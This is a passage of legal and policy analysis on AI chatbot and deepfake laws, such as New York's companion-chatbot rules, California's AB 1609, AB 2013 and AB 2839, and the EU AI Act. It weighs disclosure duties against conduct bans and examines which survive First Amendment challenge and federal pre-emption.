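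In the row on ageing, how long a function rule lasts depends on what it describes, though people often assume that such rules go out of date quickly. The nudification ban describes a result, a realistic nude of a real person without their consent, so it would also apply to new kinds of image generator. The emotion recognition ban describes a source of data, so an employer can avoid it by inferring emotions from text. New York's law does some of each. Its ban on encouraging isolation should last, but its limit on memory already seems to fit badly with assistants that people use for months.

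A function rule can also protect bystanders, as the nudification ban shows. The girl in the holiday photo never visited the website and had no chance to read a notice there, but the ban is meant to protect her. New York's law, by contrast, does nothing for Nora's friends if she tells Theo their secrets.

### Laws that use both

Few of these laws regulate only concealment or only conduct. New York's list includes both deceiving minors about being a machine, which is concealment, and sexual content, which is forbidden regardless of what the chatbot discloses. All twelve companion chatbot laws require both a notice that the user is talking to an AI and a response in a crisis.

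The AI Act combines notice requirements and bans more systematically. A company that uses emotion recognition on visitors to an exhibition has to tell them, so they can decide not to enter. The same company may not use it on its staff, who can't leave as easily. Deepfakes get similar treatment. A label is normally enough for a fake video of a politician, but a non-consensual nude is illegal even with a label. In both cases notice is the ordinary rule, and the ban covers situations where knowing the truth wouldn't protect the person harmed.

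Combining disclosure rules with rules on what the AI does can also make harm easier to prove. California's new rules require companies to write assessments of the risks to children. If an assessment warned that a chatbot encouraged dependence and the company released it unchanged, a family would no longer have to prove from the outside what the model was capable of. Companies might respond by writing vaguer assessments, so a regulator would have to check them against test conversations it ran itself.

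## Which kind of rule survives free-speech challenge in the United States?

New York's ban on flattery limits what a chatbot may tell a child, so a company could challenge it under the First Amendment, which restricts laws that limit speech. The First Amendment also restricts laws that force people to speak, so courts can strike down disclosure duties too.

The AI rule safest from a free-speech challenge is probably one that requires businesses to tell customers that a chatbot is an AI. Courts have blocked several laws that required companies to give opinions or required labels on political deepfakes. A ban on disguised microphones is even safer than the chatbot rule because it hardly involves speech.

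### Devices, notices and conversations

The US ban on spy devices mostly regulates objects rather than speech. A court can convict someone of selling a wall plug with a bug inside without considering what anyone said. Recording can matter to free speech because journalists do it, but they can still use recorders that are recognizable as recorders. The ban's advertising offence is more open to a free-speech challenge, because an advertisement is speech and the offence applies even to promoting lawful recordings.

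A disclosure duty makes a company say something it might prefer not to say. In *Regulating Bot Speech*, Lamo and Calo (2019) argue that making a bot identify itself raises serious free-speech concerns, though they accept that it seems at first to raise few. The concerns they describe come mainly from how officials would enforce the duty.

A rule about what a chatbot says may restrict speech, but a court would first have to decide whether the chatbot's output counts as speech and, if so, whose. The company behind Theo, Nora's AI companion, could argue that the messages are its own speech or that users have a right to receive them. A state could reply that no person chose the words. Rulings on political deepfakes don't answer this question, because a person decided what each video would contain and posted it.

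### Three tests for forced speech

The outcome of a challenge depends heavily on which test the judge applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests, two of them named after Supreme Court cases.

| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that dictate or restrict the content of speech, unless an exception applies | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law | The law fails |
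| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech, such as advertising | A substantial interest that the law directly advances without going further than necessary | Uncertain |
| *Zauderer* | Required commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, without an undue burden | The law survives |

A notice that Emma, the shop's chatbot, is an AI fits *Zauderer* well. It is true, nobody disputes it, and it takes one line.

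The Supreme Court gave more weight to the word "uncontroversial" in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required crisis pregnancy centres, which discourage abortion, to make certain disclosures. The court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Companies have since argued that other factual disclosures are controversial too.

Lower courts have been inconsistent. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a city's requirement that shops warn customers about radiation guidelines and carrying phones in their pockets. The judges said the warning didn't make shops take sides in a heated political controversy. But courts later rejected cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk.

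Some judges and companies would limit *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deception. This is a minority view, but a bot law could meet even that narrower test. California's AB 1609 requires a notice only if a reasonable person is likely to be misled, so the notice corrects a false impression. A shop may lose sales when Emma identifies itself as a bot, but a business has little constitutional claim to sales made by misleading people.

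Repeated reminders are harder to defend on this ground, because many users of companion apps already know the facts. Under *Central Hudson*, a company could also argue that reminders don't directly advance the state's aim, citing experiments such as Ibrahim and colleagues', in which an AI banner made no detectable difference. The state could answer that those participants were adults and had only one conversation.

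### Facts and opinions

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows how a transparency law can lose the protection that courts give to simple disclosures. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*, the California law required social media companies to report how their terms of service defined and addressed hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. They also had to supply statistics on posts flagged in those categories.

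The Ninth Circuit blocked those requirements. Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* quotes the judges' reasoning that a political opinion, such as a company's view of what counts as hate speech, doesn't become commercial speech when the company puts it into a moderation policy. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny. It suggested that a state could still require a company to publish its terms of service and existing moderation policies.

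The same court blocked a California law's requirement that businesses write reports on the risks their online services pose to children. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that the judges objected to making businesses "opine on" children's exposure to harmful content. In March 2026 the court let other parts of the law take effect, but the reporting requirement stayed blocked, according to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026).

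That ruling could make it harder to defend California's new requirement that companion chatbot companies write assessments of risks to children. The state could argue that the two laws differ because a chatbot company would be assessing how its own product behaves, whereas many of the services in the earlier case carry other people's posts. But both laws require a company to judge what might harm a child, which is what the court objected to.

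California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, may be easier to defend. Much of it requires a company to disclose a policy it wrote itself, which resembles the disclosures the *X Corp.* judges were willing to allow. The requirement to publish risk assessments is closer to the reports they blocked, but a developer would have trouble arguing that testing whether a model can help make a virus is a political topic.

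A federal judge also temporarily blocked a Colorado law that required social media platforms to warn minors about the alleged health effects of using them, as *Compelling Platforms to Convey State-Sponsored Speech* (Calvert, 2026) describes. The judge applied strict scrutiny and found that the law probably wasn't narrowly tailored. A law requiring companion apps to warn children about loneliness would risk the same result, whereas the disclosure "this is an AI" makes no claim about health.

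### The challenge to California's training-data law

The main current test of an AI transparency law is the challenge to California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the data's sources, when the developer collected the data and whether it contains personal information. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and on 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it while the case continues.

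According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Bernal considered the summaries commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. For example, a customer might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions. xAI argued that the law's real purpose was to root out bias, citing a remark by a labour federation that backed the bill, but Bernal found nothing in the law's text to support this.

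Bernal was inclined to consider the disclosures factual and uncontroversial, but he chose *Central Hudson* over *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, but he saw a "distinct possibility" that it would, since evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the law demands too much.

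xAI appealed, and Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by 28 November. Free-speech advocates don't all side with the company. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute, which litigates for free speech, describes its brief in favour of relaxed review for laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products.

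Even if xAI wins, a law that makes chatbots identify themselves could survive. Bernal moved to the stricter test because the training-data law doesn't correct a deception, whereas a notice from Emma that it is a chatbot does correct one.

### Labels on political deepfakes

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical political videos, posted one in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it as parody. California then passed AB 2839, which prohibited realistic fake election material likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning. Satirists could still post such material if they added a disclaimer in a prescribed format. Kohls's lawyers say in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* that the disclaimer would have been too large to fit on his videos.

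Judge John Mendez struck down the law in August 2025. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but the law failed strict scrutiny for several reasons, which he sets out in United States District Court, E.D. California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025):

- It punished fakes that harmed a candidate but allowed fakes that helped one, which is discrimination by viewpoint.
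- It treated speakers differently. Candidates could post fakes of themselves with a disclaimer, for example.
- Anyone who received the material could sue, even if it hadn't injured them.
- California hadn't shown that existing defamation law, fact-checking and replies from other people would be inadequate.

Mendez ruled against the law despite the disclaimer, finding that the disclaimer would "kill the joke" and was itself an undue burden. This worry was reasonable for satire, which often depends on a moment of doubt, but it applies much less to a shop's chatbot. The EU's lighter labelling rule for creative works is meant to address the same problem.

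Mendez also suggested narrower laws, which could target false statements about when or where to vote, or allow lawsuits only by candidates whom a fake had harmed. He rejected a comparison with fraud because intent to deceive isn't enough for fraud, which also requires somebody to rely on the lie or suffer an injury. That reasoning could also count against the part of SB 1001 that covers votes, which has a strict intent requirement but applies even if the bot deceived no one.

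In September 2026, a judge similarly limited a Montana law requiring disclosures on deepfake campaign material, according to Ambarian (2026) in *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*. The judge, Susan Watters, ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking the law, according to Hansen in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. Manney (2026), in *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies*, a commentary on a partisan site, attributes the result to viewpoint discrimination, which would match the first problem in California. A legislature could avoid that problem by treating flattering and damaging fakes alike, but it would still be regulating political speech.

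### Unmasking a suspected bot

Lamo and Calo object to how a bot-labelling law would be enforced. Suppose an anonymous account criticises a local police chief and somebody reports it as an unlabelled bot. The account's owner is human, but the easiest way to prove it is to reveal their identity. In Stanford CIS's *How Bots Could Hack Your Health*, Calo warns that this could violate the owner's right to remain anonymous.

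Lamo and Calo argue that bot disclosure laws are poorly suited to their stated aims and could give private companies and other governments a framework for censorship. The Knight Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* warns that imprecise labelling laws may silence the people they are supposed to protect. The takedown system that California removed from SB 1001 would have made these risks much worse.

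The usual reply to free-speech objections is to regulate only commercial bots. Calo himself notes that accounts promoting products have weaker protection than those spreading controversial information. *I Smell a Bot*, a law review comment on SB 1001, recommends expanding the law's commercial provisions so that the law no longer appears to target politics, and argues that this could preserve its democratic benefits.

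A disclosure rule limited to commerce answers most of the objection. A regulator can open a shop's website and question its chat agent, Emma, without asking any customer to prove she is human. An anonymous seller might still have to reveal their identity, but the public has a good reason to know who is taking its money. However, the rule would not cover a bot that argues about elections and sells nothing.

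### Bans on what AI may produce

xAI also sued to stop Minnesota's ban on nudification technology, but a federal judge refused to block the law in September 2026. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes his view that the balance between the two sides' interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state". He also counted it against xAI that the company waited almost three months to sue. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticises the delay as a poor reason to deny protection for speech.

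Neither ground settles whether the ban is constitutional. Masnick and Gellis's *strict scrutiny*, a collection of Techdirt posts, includes a July argument that Minnesota's law is "ridiculously overbroad", although the same post condemns the apps. A ban limited to realistic nudes of identifiable people without their consent would be easier to defend, because it would address a specific injury to a specific person.

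New York's S9051B is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. If a court decides that chatbot output is protected speech, the ban on personal opinions and flattery would regulate that speech by its content and would normally face strict scrutiny. The state could cite its interest in protecting children, but it would still have to explain why that requires stopping a chatbot tutor from praising a good essay.

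### Can Washington override the states?

A state law that survives the First Amendment can still be *pre-empted*, meaning that a valid federal law overrides it because the two conflict. California's AB 2655 would have made large platforms remove political deepfakes that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Judge Mendez struck it down because it conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* describes the appeal.

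No comparable federal statute covers AI in general. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* stated in October 2026 that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and described a court fight over Colorado's rules as the test case. President Trump's December 2025 executive order opposes state AI laws but can't repeal them, because an executive order only directs the federal government.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested each federal attempt to pre-empt state AI laws since that order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the group's position that federal agencies can't override these laws either. That is right unless Congress has given an agency the power to issue rules that do so.

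In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft AI bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Until a bill like this passes, companies have to follow the state laws that courts haven't blocked. A federal disclosure law would also have to satisfy the First Amendment.

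### Drafting a rule that can survive

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, connect the disclosure to a product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. For a bot law, their advice and the rulings point towards a few specific choices:

- Require the notice from businesses that offer a chatbot to customers, and leave private accounts alone.
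- Apply it where a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human.
- Require one plain fact, and let the company choose wording that fits the medium.
- Apply the same rule whatever opinion the chatbot expresses.
- Let officials check the product themselves, so that nobody has to prove they are human.

AB 1609 already does most of this. A function rule can also survive a free-speech challenge, but legislators have to define the harm much more precisely and show why a milder law wouldn't prevent it.

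The notice most likely to survive a free-speech challenge isn't always the most useful. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, revealing a campaign chatbot's instructions worked far better than an AI label. A law requiring a real campaign to publish those instructions would compel political speech, so it would probably face strict scrutiny. A state would have a better chance of requiring a shop to disclose whether it told its shopping assistant to promote the most profitable shoes, because that is a fact about a commercial product.
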